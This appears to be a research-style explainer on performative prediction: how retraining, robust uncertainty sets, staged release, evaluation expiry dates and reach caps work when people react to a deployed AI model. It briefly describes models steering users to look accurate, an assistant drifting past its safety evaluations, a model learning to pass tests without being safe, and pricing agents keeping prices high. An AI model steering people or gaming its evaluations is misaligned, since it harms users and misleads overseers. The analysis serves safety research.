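Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that convergence is no longer certain if any of the three assumptions fails. The loss of the large neural networks used in modern AI is not convex in their settings, so the theorem does not show that retraining will work for them, although it may.

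Even when the theorem applies, convergence can take a long time, because a round is complete only once people have reacted and engineers have collected the results. If each round takes six months, five rounds take two and a half years. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that throughout this time the company is using a model that is not the best one for its environment.

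### An accurate model can still be a bad one

Engineers can check fairly easily whether a model is stable. They collect data under current conditions, fit the best model they can, and see whether it beats the one in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never challenge it. A model is performatively optimal if it does best once people have reacted to it. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to certify this, engineers would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that it would itself produce, and they never see those data.

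If the response is strong, there may be several stable models, and the starting point determines which one retraining reaches. In the earlier bank example, a forecast that a share x of depositors will withdraw leads a share 3x² − 2x³ of all depositors to do so. Suppose the forecaster publishes each outcome as the next forecast.

| First forecast | Next five forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10, 0.03 |
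| 0.60 | 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 |

Both series end with accurate forecasts, but the second also ends with a ruined bank. Trivedi and colleagues call the starting points that lead to an equilibrium its basin of attraction. They define the "equilibrium selection risk" of a deployment as the social welfare lost when the deployment moves society from one basin to another. A system can pose this risk even if none of its actions are misaligned.

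### Retraining an agent

Mandal and colleagues extend these ideas to reinforcement learning, where both the transition rule and the rewards may depend on the policy. They use a one-state example to show that a stable policy can yield less reward than another policy. An agent repeatedly chooses between actions a and b. If it chooses a with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − eθ for a and 0.5 + eθ for b, where e is a positive number below 0.25.

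Whenever θ is above zero, b pays more, so a retrained agent will always choose b. Both actions then pay 0.5, and the agent has no reason to change. But if it chose a a quarter of the time, it would earn

0.25 × (0.5 − e/4) + 0.75 × (0.5 + e/4) = 0.5 + e/8

per step, or 0.525 at e = 0.2. Choosing a now and then raises what b pays. Retraining misses this because it treats the current payments as fixed.

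Repeated retraining may also never settle on one policy. Suppose the sales agent from the earlier example deals with half the market. It makes an offer in a share q of its interactions and takes the standing deal, worth 0.65, in the rest. Only the offers provoke a reaction, so counterparties accept with probability 0.75 − 0.2q. If the agent always makes offers, acceptance falls to 0.55 and the retrained agent switches entirely to the standing deal. Acceptance then recovers to 0.75, the agent detects this through a few test offers, and its next version always makes offers again. The agent alternates forever between earning 0.55 and 0.65 per step.

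The policy jumps because a tiny change in acceptance can change which action is best. Mandal and colleagues smooth out such jumps by subtracting a penalty from the agent's objective. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squares of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so it is smallest when the agent spreads its choices evenly. With λ = 0.2 and frequencies counted per step, the sales agent's next value of q is 0.5 + (0.1 − 0.2q)/0.4. Starting from 1, q goes to 0.25, 0.63 and 0.44, and converges to 0.5. Acceptance is then 0.65, so offers and the standing deal are worth the same.

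Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − γ)^4,

where S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p are the response strengths of the rewards and the transitions. This can be very demanding. With 10 states, γ = 0.9, fixed rewards and ε_p = 0.001, λ must exceed about 190,000. Since the highest possible return is 10 if no reward exceeds 1, a penalty of that size would determine the policy almost by itself.

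In practice, a much smaller penalty may be enough. The researchers simulated an agent that guides a figure across a grid while other agents can override its moves by giving up some reward. With the penalty λ set to 1, retraining converged when the other agents adjusted smoothly to the agent's policy, but not when they switched sharply to their best response. For a given sharpness, retraining converged only if λ was large enough.

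When engineers have limited data, the theory also requires the current policy to sometimes take the actions that the next policy will need. Without its test offers, the sales agent would never find out that acceptance had recovered. It would keep taking the standing deal, and nothing in its records would suggest a mistake.

### When people react gradually

Customers may need months to get used to a new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this kind of delay by making each round's environment depend on the previous environment as well as the current policy. An engineer could retrain every round, or keep a policy for several rounds and retrain on data from only the last round. The paper adds a third method, which also keeps the policy for several rounds but retrains on data from all of them, giving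 more weight to recent rounds.

The paper proves that waiting between retrainings reduces the number needed. Waiting also allows a smaller penalty if the environment depends strongly on its own past and only weakly on the current policy. In the paper's grid simulations, the method that mixed data from three rounds converged fastest, although it retrained only a third as often as the method that retrained every round.

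Waiting for people to adjust before updating a forecast can also make things worse. Suppose the drivers who react sharply to traffic forecasts change their habits slowly, so that each day the road's fullness moves only halfway towards the level that the forecast would eventually produce. If both the forecast and the fullness start at 0.6, a service that updates its forecast daily publishes 0.475, 0.506 and 0.498, and converges to 0.5. If it instead keeps each forecast until drivers have fully adjusted, their slowness no longer dampens the swings, and its forecasts vary as widely as when drivers reacted at once. Rank and colleagues' guarantee for waiting also requires a large enough penalty, which this service doesn't have.

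### What retraining converges to

Most convergence results require a weak reaction. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can cope with a strong one if part of the outcome does not depend on the model. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video. Watch time depends partly on a stable signal s, such as the video's quality, and partly on the prediction f itself, because the platform gives more prominence to videos that it expects people to watch. On average, watch time is as + bf. If the platform minimises squared error plus a penalty p on large predictions, each new prediction is

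f_next = (as + bf) / (1 + p).

Retraining converges to a·s/(1 + p − b) from any starting point if b lies between −(1 + p) and 1 + p. The table uses a = 1, a video with s = 1, and a starting prediction of zero.

| Model's influence b | Penalty p | First four new predictions | Limit | Watch time at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.63, 0.66, 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
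| 1.5 | 0 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 | none | none |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.88, 1.16, 1.37 | 2 | 4 |

Engineers usually add such a penalty to stop a model from fitting noise. Here it limits how much the model amplifies its own influence, so retraining settles even when that influence is stronger than the signal. But it settles on wrong predictions. With p = 1, people watch exactly twice as long as the platform predicts. The ranking is still right, because a video of twice the quality gets twice the prediction, and Hardt concludes that retraining preserves rankings but not absolute numbers. A guarantee about the order of the results could therefore survive retraining, but one stated in minutes would not.

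Even the ranking is reliable only if the model influences every video equally. Hardt also analyses the case where b varies between videos, and the formula for the limit can then place a worse video above a better one. With p = 1, a video of quality 1 and b = 1.5 gets a prediction of 2, while a video of quality 1.2 and b = 0.5 gets 0.8. The first video benefits more from prominence, and retraining treats that benefit as if it were quality.

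Removing the penalty does not always lead to a better end point. Without it, the only stable prediction at b = 1.5 is as/(1 − b), or −2 for the video in the table. Quality and watch time can both be negative if the platform measures them relative to the average. A platform that did this and deployed the stable model would find every prediction correct on average, but it would hide its best videos and promote its worst.

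Convergence can also be slow. If the model's influence accounts for 90 percent of the outcome and quality for 10 percent, then a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, and the predictions eventually match quality exactly. But each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove 90 percent of the original error.

Engineers may not have to wait that long to measure the reaction. Two rounds of retraining are enough if nothing else changes. In the last row of the table, the prediction rises by 0.5 in the first round and by 0.375 in the second. The second rise is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying 0.75 by 1 + p gives the model's influence, b = 1.5. If outside events raised the signal from 1 to 1.2 between the rounds, the same calculation would give 1.9.

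The result depends on a stable signal. If a = 0, the model only reproduces its starting point, which fades or grows from round to round. A stable signal is also not necessarily a good one. If people tend to linger on upsetting videos wherever the platform puts them, retraining will promote those videos. Hardt's theorem concerns where the predictions end up, so it does not limit the harm a model can do before then. In the earlier medical example, one round of wrong risk scores was enough to leave a whole group of patients untreated.

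Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from their own output. If a tenth of the text in every round is fresh human writing, the model's distance from human writing shrinks by a tenth per round. If developers instead keep all their old data and add equal amounts of human and generated text each time, the distance after t rounds is roughly proportional to 1/√t, so making it ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Both results assume that human writing stays the same. Yakura and colleagues' study of podcasts suggests that people are picking up words from chatbots, so human text may not be fully independent of the models.

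### Reaction and drift together

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study retraining when outside drift and self-caused shift occur together. In their model, a share w of the data comes from a source that ignores the deployed model but may change over time, and the rest reacts to the model. The condition for convergence then becomes

(1 − w) × εβ/c < 1.

A reaction with a ratio of 1.5 would normally be too strong, but if the model doesn't affect half of the data, the ratio falls to 0.75. Outside influences can therefore make retraining more reliable, much as a stable signal does.

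The stable model also changes whenever the outside source does. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with always having the current stable model, is at most a constant times the sum of the initial distance from the stable model and the total distance the stable model moves. If the stable model moves by 0.01 per round and the ratio is 0.75, the retrained model ends up at most 0.01/(1 − 0.75) = 0.04 behind, or at most 0.02 behind if the ratio is 0.5.

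For safety guarantees, a bounded lag may be nearly as good as convergence, since engineers who knew the bound could add it to the margin of their uncertainty set. But to know the bound, they would need to know how fast the outside world will change. They might be able to estimate this if customers' incomes follow a steady trend, but a pandemic could move the stable model further in a month than it had moved in years.

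### Anticipating the reaction

An agent with foresight would choose its policy with the reaction in mind. In the sales example, the return per step is

q × (0.75 − 0.2q) + (1 − q) × 0.65 = 0.65 + 0.1q − 0.2q²,

which is highest at q = 0.25. The agent then earns 0.6625, slightly more than the 0.65 it earns under the stable policy. Acceptance is 0.70, which happens to be on the edge of the engineers' original uncertainty set, while the stable policy lowers it to 0.65, well outside. Foresight can thus keep the world within the original model.

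If the engineers have a good simulation of how people react, they can search for a performatively optimal policy without affecting anyone. Otherwise they have to deploy policies and observe the reactions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably gets close to such a policy in a number of evaluations that grows only polynomially with the desired precision. The algorithm tests small changes to the policy in opposite directions, measures each version in the environment that version produces, and moves towards the better results.

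When the sales agent operates at q = 0.5, offers and the standing deal both earn 0.65 in its logs, so retraining changes nothing. If the company instead tries q = 0.45 and q = 0.55 and waits for counterparties to react to each, it earns 0.6545 and 0.6445 respectively. It then learns that making fewer offers would be better, which it could not learn from any amount of data from q = 0.5 alone.

Running enough of these trials can take a long time. The number of evaluations in Chen and Huang's theorem grows with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. If counterparties need six months to react, even the two trials above take a year, unless the company can run them in separate markets. The theorem also requires smooth reactions and a penalty that is large compared with the response strength. The experiments were simulations. The algorithm gives every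 action a minimum probability in every state, which is acceptable for a price offer but not for an action that could kill someone.

Engineers can rule out some models without deploying them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that use all the data from each deployment, not just the final score. Suppose the current model has a loss of 0.20, and another would have a loss of 0.30 on the same data. If, given the response strength, people's reaction could lower that second loss by at most 0.05, to 0.25, the second model cannot be the best, so engineers don't need to deploy it. But this works only if they have a trustworthy upper limit on the response strength. A limit that is too low could exclude the best model.

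Outside drift makes the search harder. Lee and Zrnic's guarantee for search methods is weaker than the one for retraining, because its error bound also grows with the number of model settings and the square root of the number of rounds. It also requires the risk after people react to be convex, and a strong reaction can make that risk non-convex even when the loss is convex.

### Making people easier to predict

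A model can also come to fit the world because the world has changed to fit the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and separate it from learning with a simple identity. If φ is the current model and θ is a possible replacement, the risk of θ after deployment is

Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term is θ's error in predicting people as they are now. The term in brackets is how much the risk changes because people react to θ. A model can do well by making the first term small or the bracketed term negative.

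Suppose a video site can choose between two models that predict what people will watch next. One is carefully fitted to viewers' tastes, is wrong 25 percent of the time, and does not affect what they like. The other always predicts crime dramas and shows viewers little else. On current data it would be wrong 40 percent of the time, but after a few months it has steered viewers into watching crime dramas 90 percent of the time, which cuts its error to 10 percent. If the site judged the models only by their error after deployment, it would choose the second, even though that model uses no information about individual viewers.

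Ordinary retraining would not pick the second model, because it looks worse on current data. But if the site deployed it for some other reason, the new data would support it, and retraining could keep it in place. Foresight removes the accidental protection against choosing this model, because a search for the performatively optimal policy counts any change in people that lowers the error as an improvement. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site showed that a learner can lower its error by changing people even without explicit foresight. How much a real firm could change people this way depends on its performative power.

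Whether steering is harmful depends on the goal. Kehrenberg and colleagues give an example of an intended effect, in which a school predicts which students will drop out and hopes to change those outcomes. Accuracy alone would not reveal a harmful case, as with the model that withheld radiotherapy. After the switch to crime dramas, the model would still meet a guarantee about its error rate even though the site no longer served the tastes people had before. Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even if a system predicted every reaction, an open society could not accept outcomes that people had no recognised way to contest.

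### How far can anyone predict reactions?

Trivedi and colleagues base their doubts about foresight on three limits to prediction, which they call novelty, reflexivity and combinatorial explosion.

A capable system creates situations that have never existed, so past data cannot show how people will behave once it operates at scale and they know about it. This argument from novelty is convincing for predictions made before deployment, as the two markets with identical logs showed. But retraining doesn't require predicting the first reaction, because it can use data from that reaction, and under Hardt's assumptions two rounds are enough to measure the reaction's strength. Novelty therefore mainly undermines the first guarantee, unless the first reaction is irreversible or each new version is different enough to provoke a new kind of reaction. AI developers now replace their models every few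 months, so people may often still be reacting to one version when the next arrives.

Morgenstern pointed out that people respond to the prediction itself, an effect called reflexivity. Trivedi and colleagues give financial markets and epidemics as examples. They add that agents that model each other face a regress, which they must eventually end by treating something as fixed.

The fixed-point theorem for forecasts and the convergence results partly answer this question. If people do not respond too strongly to a prediction, retraining can find one that accounts for its own effect. Retraining only needs to observe the overall response, so it does not have to model anyone's thoughts.

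People may also respond to the retraining itself, which is a harder problem. Suppose counterparties know that a sales agent retrains every month on the offers they accept. They could refuse good offers this month to get better ones next month. The data would then depend on how the company updates the model as well as on the current model, so a distribution map without memory could not describe the data. Rank and colleagues allow the environment to depend on its own past, but still assume it responds by a fixed, smooth rule. A counterparty who has worked out how the agent learns, and who plans several rounds ahead, need not follow such a rule.

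Combinatorial explosion refers to the number of possible combinations of people, institutions and algorithms, each with its own beliefs and goals. No agent could predict them all, but predicting a total may often be enough, as in the earlier example of 20 offers. The traffic service needs to know how many drivers will avoid a road, not which ones or why. Hardt's method summarises the whole reaction to a video in one number.

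For agents that act over many steps, the conditions for convergence become more demanding as the number of states grows. When transitions react to the policy, the penalty that Mandal and colleagues require grows with the number of states to the power of 5/2, so doubling the number of states makes it almost six times larger. Mandal and Radanović later extended the approach to environments with very many states, but only by assuming that a limited set of known features describes how those environments work. Engineers can choose such features for a market with one product and one kind of offer, but nobody yet knows which features would be enough for an assistant that talks to millions of people about anything they like.

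## Which safeguards still work when the environment reacts?

Retraining requires data on how people react, which engineers don't have when they first deploy an agent. Until they have it, they can allow for the reaction in advance, let it happen in small steps, watch for it, or limit how much of it the agent can cause. Each safeguard depends on an assumption about how people will react.

### Uncertainty sets that move with the policy

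In the offers example, the engineers' uncertainty set ran from 0.70 to 0.80 regardless of the agent's reach, m. If they know that the acceptance rate falls by 0.4m, they can shift the set to run from 0.70 − 0.4m to 0.80 − 0.4m. The true rate then stays in the middle of the set and the guarantee always holds, but the guaranteed floor falls from 7 to 7 − 4m.

| Reach m | Moving set | Guaranteed return from offers | Actual return from offers | Robust choice |
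|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 7.0 | 7.5 | offers |
| 0.05 | 0.68 to 0.78 | 6.8 | 7.3 | offers |
| 0.125 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 6.5 | 7.0 | either |
| 0.20 | 0.62 to 0.72 | 6.2 | 6.7 | standing deal |

When the agent reaches between 12.5 and 25 percent of the market, it is too cautious, because it takes the standing deal for 6.5 when making offers would earn more. This is still much better than using a fixed set wide enough to cover every reach, because the agent would then never make an offer.

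But the engineers have to know the response strength. If they assume 0.4 and it is actually 1.2, acceptance leaves the moving set when reach hits 0.05/(1.2 − 0.4), or about 6 percent. A fixed set would have failed at about 4 percent, so correcting by the wrong amount helps only a little.

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, guard against this kind of error by considering every distribution map that stays within a chosen distance ρ of the engineers' best guess for every model. They pick the model with the lowest worst-case loss over all these maps. If the true map is among them, the loss after people react cannot exceed that worst case.

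A trading problem equivalent to a toy example of theirs shows how this changes behaviour. Each share earns less as the trader buys more, and buying q shares earns q(1 − 0.5q) on average. The best amount is 1, which earns 0.5. But if the average profit per share could be 0.5 lower than the trader thinks, buying 1 could earn nothing, while buying 0.5 would still earn at least 0.125. The robust trader therefore buys half as much, and earns 0.375 instead of 0.5 if the original guess was right. In this example, being robust to an uncertain reaction means doing less of what people react to.

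Xue and Sun tested the method on real credit records with simulated reactions, in which applicants changed three of nine features to look like safer borrowers. The engineers' model assumed a response strength of 0.5, but the true strength varied around that value. A larger ρ gave more even results across the possible strengths, and the robust models could improve the worst case more when the range of possible errors was wider. In another test, the engineers knew how applicants would change two features but wrongly treated the other seven as fixed. The robust model did better when this mistake was moderate or large, and worse when there was no mistake.

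Xue and Sun say that ρ is hard to choose without further information. One of their procedures picks a radius just large enough to cover a list of plausible maps, so the guarantee covers only reactions that someone thought to list. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) instead estimates the set from reactions in the data, and recommends that engineers who retrain combine the initial model with the data from all their deployments. This gives a tighter guarantee, but only after some people have reacted.

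Engineers can also re-centre the set on fresh data after each deployment. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, prove that retraining this way converges to a stable model if the response is weak enough. In their credit simulations, the robust model was more accurate than an ordinary one when applicants reacted, but less accurate when they did not. The robust model's accuracy after deployment improved as the reaction got stronger. Wang and colleagues explain that the model pushed applicants into a pattern that was easier to classify, so some of the gain came from steering the applicants. Because the set is centred on people's reaction to the previous model, a large change in the model could provoke a reaction outside the set until retraining settles.

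Some counterparties may also mislead the agent on purpose. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) adapts how agents are retrained to handle data in which an adversary has corrupted a fraction of the points in any way it likes. This could protect a sales agent against a few deceptive customers, but it would help much less against a campaign that most of the market joined.

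### Planning for the worst without a complete model

Infra-Bayesian decision rules use coarse models like the household robot's, which has probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for how people behave. The agent averages over the probabilities and judges each policy by its result in the worst of the remaining possibilities.

An agent that chooses the policy with the best worst case has to keep a record, as it learns, of what that policy would have earned in the futures its observations have ruled out. Otherwise it might abandon the policy partway through, because the worst case after one observation can differ from the worst case for the policy as a whole.

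Aryal and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind. Besides the predictor puzzle, they tested it on two slot machines whose chances of paying 1 could change every round, possibly in response to the agent. The first machine's chance lay between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always chose the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent needs a prior, and some priors lead it to the first machine, which may pay only 0.3 on average. The comparison slightly favors the new agent, since a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed ranges would also choose the second machine, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. Their agent also stays with the second machine however well the first pays, because an adversary could be using those payouts as a lure.

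In a harder test, one machine paid out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and the agent had to find out which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying machine also had a small chance of reducing the agent's reward by 1,000. The Bayesian agents in the table pick whichever machine has the higher expected reward.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
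|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with correct beliefs and far better than one with badly wrong beliefs. But in mostly safe worlds, the same approach gave up nearly all the available gain. Its regret was 39.6, which is what an agent loses by using the worse machine 99 times, at 0.4 each time.

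These toy problems are much simpler than real deployments. They have no states, so nothing the agent does changes the situation it faces next. The researchers supplied a short list of hypotheses, and in the trap test the machines did not react to the agent. A sales agent would have to work out for itself which reactions to consider, over many steps and with far more possibilities. Aryal and colleagues leave problems with several steps and large sets of hypotheses to future work.

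The theory suggests that an agent need not always give up so much reward to be this cautious. Appel and Kosoy point out that several coarse models can be true at once. Suppose a sales agent considers both "acceptance stays between 0.35 and 0.80" and "acceptance stays between 0.70 and 0.80". If acceptance never falls below 0.70, both are true, and an agent with low regret will earn about as much on average as the narrower model guarantees. If acceptance falls to 0.55, only the wider model is true, and the agent is still guaranteed roughly the value of the standing deal. But their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one could learn at a similar rate.

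### Loosening a threshold step by step

Some systems have a setting that is certain to be safe. For example, a bank cannot lose money on automatic loan approvals if it makes none. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from such a setting and loosen it in steps, collecting new data after people react to each step.

Suppose the bank's model predicts each applicant's probability of default. The bank automatically approves everyone at or below a cutoff and sends the rest to its staff. It wants at most 3 percent of applicants to receive automatic approval and then default. At each step it uses data collected under the current cutoff and, for every looser cutoff, adds up three numbers:

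- the measured risk of the looser cutoff on the current data;
- an allowance for sampling error;
- a guard against people's reaction, equal to a constant τ times the distance between the two cutoffs.

The bank moves to the loosest cutoff whose total is at most 3 percent, and stops when the steps become too small to matter.

Suppose that on data collected at cutoff c, a new cutoff c′ has a risk of c′(0.05 + 0.04c). The 0.04c term is there because applicants learn to look safer than they are. The sampling allowance is 0.002 and τ is 0.05.

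| Step | New cutoff | Risk before people react | Risk after they react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2.8% | 2.8% |

A bank that ignored the reaction would go straight to a cutoff of 0.56, expecting a risk of 2.8 percent, and end up with 4.1 percent.

Li and colleagues prove that if τ is at least as large as the response strength, then with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, the risk stays within the limit at every step. The risk at the final setting is also close to the limit, so the bank is not needlessly strict. The bank needs to know the most that a given change in the cutoff could alter the risk, but not how applicants will react. The proof also assumes that tightening the cutoff never increases the loss.

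Their experiments used real credit records and simulated applicants, who lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough to win approval. With 2,000 applicants per step and a large enough τ, the method kept the risk within its limit. The final risk was also within the limit for some values of τ below the largest response strength they estimated, so the condition can be stricter than necessary. Larger values of τ led to smaller steps and more rounds. When the researchers instead limited the average of the worst 10 percent of losses, they used 10,000 applicants per step. The theorem then required τ to be ten times the response strength, because a small change across the population could fall entirely on the worst tenth.

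The guarantee can fail if τ is too small, but the method may never leave the safe setting if τ is too large for the amount of data. Many systems have no safe setting. An emergency department, for example, is not safe if it treats nobody. Even for the bank, the guarantee covers only automatic approvals, not mistakes by the staff who review everyone else.

### Releasing the agent in stages

In a staged release, the company gives the agent a small share of the market, measures the reaction, and expands that share only as far as the measurement justifies. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar procedure for predictive models, in which engineers deploy a variety of models, use the results to estimate how people respond, and choose the best model given that estimate.

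The first stage should be large enough to make the reaction detectable. In the offers example, detecting it at 1 percent of the market took nearly 50,000 offers. At 5 percent, acceptance falls by 0.02 instead of 0.004, and about 2,000 offers are enough. With 30,000 offers at that share, the company could estimate the response strength at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Even at 0.5, acceptance would stay at or above 0.70 until the agent's share passed 10 percent, so the company could expand that far with some confidence. This assumes the company can separate the reaction from outside drift, for example by keeping the agent out of some comparable markets.

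Extrapolation is only safe if the reaction grows steadily. Trivedi and colleagues cite models of collective behaviour in which each person acts once enough others have. For example, 100 customers might be deciding whether to boycott an agent. One will do so regardless, another will join once one person has, another once two people have, and so on up to 99. The first customer's boycott sets off all the others. If the customer who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, only the first customer boycotts. A company could hardly tell these two markets apart by studying its customers, and a pilot too small to provoke the first customer would show no reaction in either.

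One way around this is to give the agent a large share of a small market. If it handles half the sales in one town, the company can see how people react to a share that large while most of the country is unaffected. But the town has to be isolated. A national newspaper or regulator might ignore the trial, then react strongly when the agent is used everywhere.

Delayed reactions can be just as misleading. Suppose a company starts with 1 percent of the market and doubles the agent's reach every month, while counterparties take six months to react. After six months the agent has 64 percent of the market, but acceptance has fallen by only 0.004, in response to the original 1 percent. The company would estimate a response strength of about 0.006 when the true value is 0.4. If it waited six months at each stage, its estimate would be right, but the expansion would take three years. By then it would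 probably have replaced the agent, perhaps with one that provokes a different reaction.

### Safety claims with an expiry date

If engineers can't be sure how long a guarantee will last, they can at least give it an expiry date. Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) argues for this for models that keep learning from their users. In one example, a coding assistant refuses to help with hacking when evaluators test it. Many users who object to a refusal turn out to have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less often, and after six months the test results no longer describe its behavior.

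The post proposes that regulators require developers to state how long an evaluation is valid, keep logs of what a model learns, and repeat the evaluation when the model drifts too far from the version they tested. It concedes that none of these ideas is fully developed. Under constant testing, a model that learns from its tests may also learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe.

For a model that does not learn from users, the post treats an evaluation as valid until the next update. That is reasonable for a test of what the model can do, such as whether it can write malware, but too lenient for a claim about results. In the offers example, acceptance fell from 0.75 to 0.55 even though the sales agent's program never changed, so a limit on the model's drift would not detect the fall. To catch a shift the agent causes, new evaluations have to be triggered by measurements of the environment.

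Current rules already require some repeated evaluation. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for model evaluations throughout a model's life and continued assessment of whether the developer's safeguards work. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the cycle: lighter evaluations at set trigger points, a full risk assessment before release, monitoring afterwards, and another full assessment before each update of the developer's report. The code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the underlying law in other ways. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's powers to enforce that law were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

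According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's safety policy now commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the authority to request outside review of these reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger safeguards at certain capability thresholds. But a model could stay below every such threshold while its reach, and so people's reaction to it, kept growing.

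A fixed reporting schedule suits agents that gain market share slowly better than those that gain it quickly. On the earlier figures, a report every six months would be in time for an agent that gains one percentage point of the market a month, but even a report every three months would be late for one that gains five. The sales company could instead let the claim expire on a set date, when the agent's reach hits 10 percent, or when measured acceptance falls to 0.71, whichever comes first. Acceptance measured over 10,000 offers is accurate to within about 0.01, so a trigger at 0.71 leaves just enough margin.

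An expiry date limits how long people rely on an outdated claim. It doesn't prevent harm before that date, and it achieves little if the agent keeps running afterwards. A company that has dismissed its human sales staff may find it very hard to switch the agent off while engineers prepare a new evaluation.

### Tests in which the other side adapts

Engineers could also test for the environment's reaction before release. Trivedi and colleagues call a test static if its conditions would be the same for any system, and dynamic if other participants adapt to the system under test. Making a static test larger or more varied doesn't help with self-caused shift, because nothing in it responds to the system. Trivedi and colleagues list several kinds of dynamic test, each with its own weakness.

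| Method | Who or what adapts | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated societies | Artificial actors that keep learning | Would real people respond in the same way? |
| Repeated sessions with people | Participants who return after a break | Do the participants and intervals resemble real use? |
| Adaptive attack tests | Attackers that learn from each attempt | Do they resemble the attackers the system will meet? |
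| Prediction markets and similar schemes | Markets whose outcomes depend on the system's outputs | Are the participants and incentives realistic? |
| Reweighted logs | So far, nobody | Do the logs resemble conditions under the new policy? |

A dynamic test should also meet four requirements. The artificial participants should adapt strategically and at a realistic speed. The designers have to decide how deeply the participants reason about a system that is reasoning about them. They also have to specify which kind of equilibrium they are measuring, because the same system can do well in one and badly in another. Scores must be comparable across systems, which is hard when each system changes the participants it meets. Trivedi and colleagues find no existing method that meets all four requirements. In many tests for dangerous capabilities, for instance, the other participants follow a script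 instead of adapting.

The speed and strength of the simulated reaction can determine the test's result. If simulated counterparties respond with a strength of 0.2 when real ones respond with 0.4, the sales agent's guarantee will appear to hold until it has 25 percent of the market, twice the true figure. A staged release can help, because engineers could adjust the simulation until it reproduces the reaction they measured at a 5 percent market share, then use it to explore larger shares. The simulation would still miss a boycott that begins at 20 percent unless they had built one in.

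A dynamic test is therefore better at finding a harmful reaction than at ruling one out. If two pricing agents keep prices high in a simulation, their developers learn of the problem before any customer is overcharged. But if the agents compete properly in the simulation, they may still keep prices high against other rivals.

### Limits on reach and impact

A cap on reach requires less information than most safeguards. If response strength is at most 0.4, a sales agent limited to 12.5 percent of the market never pushes acceptance below 0.70, so the original guarantee holds unless outside drift breaks it. The company doesn't have to extrapolate if it sets the cap at a level the agent has held for years without trouble.

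In this example, the cap need not reduce profits. If the company uses offers for a share m of the market and the standing deal for the rest, offers beat the standing deal by 1 − 4m. The company's total gain is therefore proportional to m(1 − 4m), which is highest at exactly 12.5 percent. That is a coincidence of the numbers chosen here, and in most markets a cap would reduce the company's profits.

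Eight companies using copies of the same agent could each obey a cap of 12.5 percent and still cover the whole market. The cap has to apply to all copies combined, and probably to similar agents as well, since counterparties may not distinguish between them. Only a regulator or the agent's developer can enforce that, and a developer that earns money from every copy has little reason to do so.

Engineers could instead penalise the agent for changing how people behave, but they would have to estimate how people would have behaved without it. That requires separating the agent's influence from other causes of change. A penalty on all change also discourages improvements. It would penalise a tutor for teaching well, and a sepsis model could avoid it by never altering a patient's outcome. To penalise only harmful changes, someone has to decide which changes are harmful, and the people best placed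 to judge may be the ones the agent has influenced.

### Deferring to a person

An agent can also stop and ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. It then doesn't need to predict every reaction, as long as someone competent is available and waiting does no harm. In theory, an agent with a good mentor can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

The agent has to notice that something has changed, which is especially hard when the agent itself caused the change. The customer, the product and the price may look exactly as they did in training, with only the odds of acceptance different. An alarm that detects unusual inputs would not go off. The agent needs an alarm that compares predicted outcomes with actual ones, and this comparison takes many offers to give a clear signal.

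Referring unfamiliar cases to staff also creates an uneven workload. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions a day and refers 1 percent of them to staff, who can review 1,000 a day. If a new regulation or a boycott makes a fifth of its cases unfamiliar, it will refer 20,000 that day. The company must then delay most of them, hire many more reviewers or let the agent decide when its judgement is least reliable.

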